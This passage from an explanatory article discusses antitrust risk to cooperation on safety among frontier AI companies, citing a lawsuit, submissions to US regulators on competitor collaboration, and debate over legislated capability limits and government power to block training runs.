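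The companies can answer that executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily agreed to anything. Amodei had also asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety discussions, which suggests that he knew of the legal risk. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Felstead (2025) argues more broadly in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that competition can push companies to neglect safety, and that fear of antitrust law may deter cooperation that would help everyone.

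There is some agreement about which kinds of cooperation between competitors should be legal. In February American regulators asked for views on new guidance about such cooperation. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to explicitly protect joint work on AI safety and security. Andreessen Horowitz's *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) also supports protection for shared tests and warnings about misuse. But the investment firm, which backs many start-ups, wants regulators to keep treating exchanges of companies' future output and innovation plans as "highly suspect".

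That would allow two companies to share a test for hidden loyalties. OpenAI's proposed limits would be much harder to defend, because companies would be agreeing on how good their products may become. If Congress set the limits instead, there would be no agreement between competitors to challenge, and even the subscribers suing the companies accept that the companies may lobby for such a law. But an agency able to stop a training run could also punish a company that had refused a president's demands, as the Pentagon punished Anthropic. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for blocking models so that officials cannot make such decisions arbitrarily or in secret. A company that challenged a decision in court might still wait months for a final ruling, as Anthropic did.
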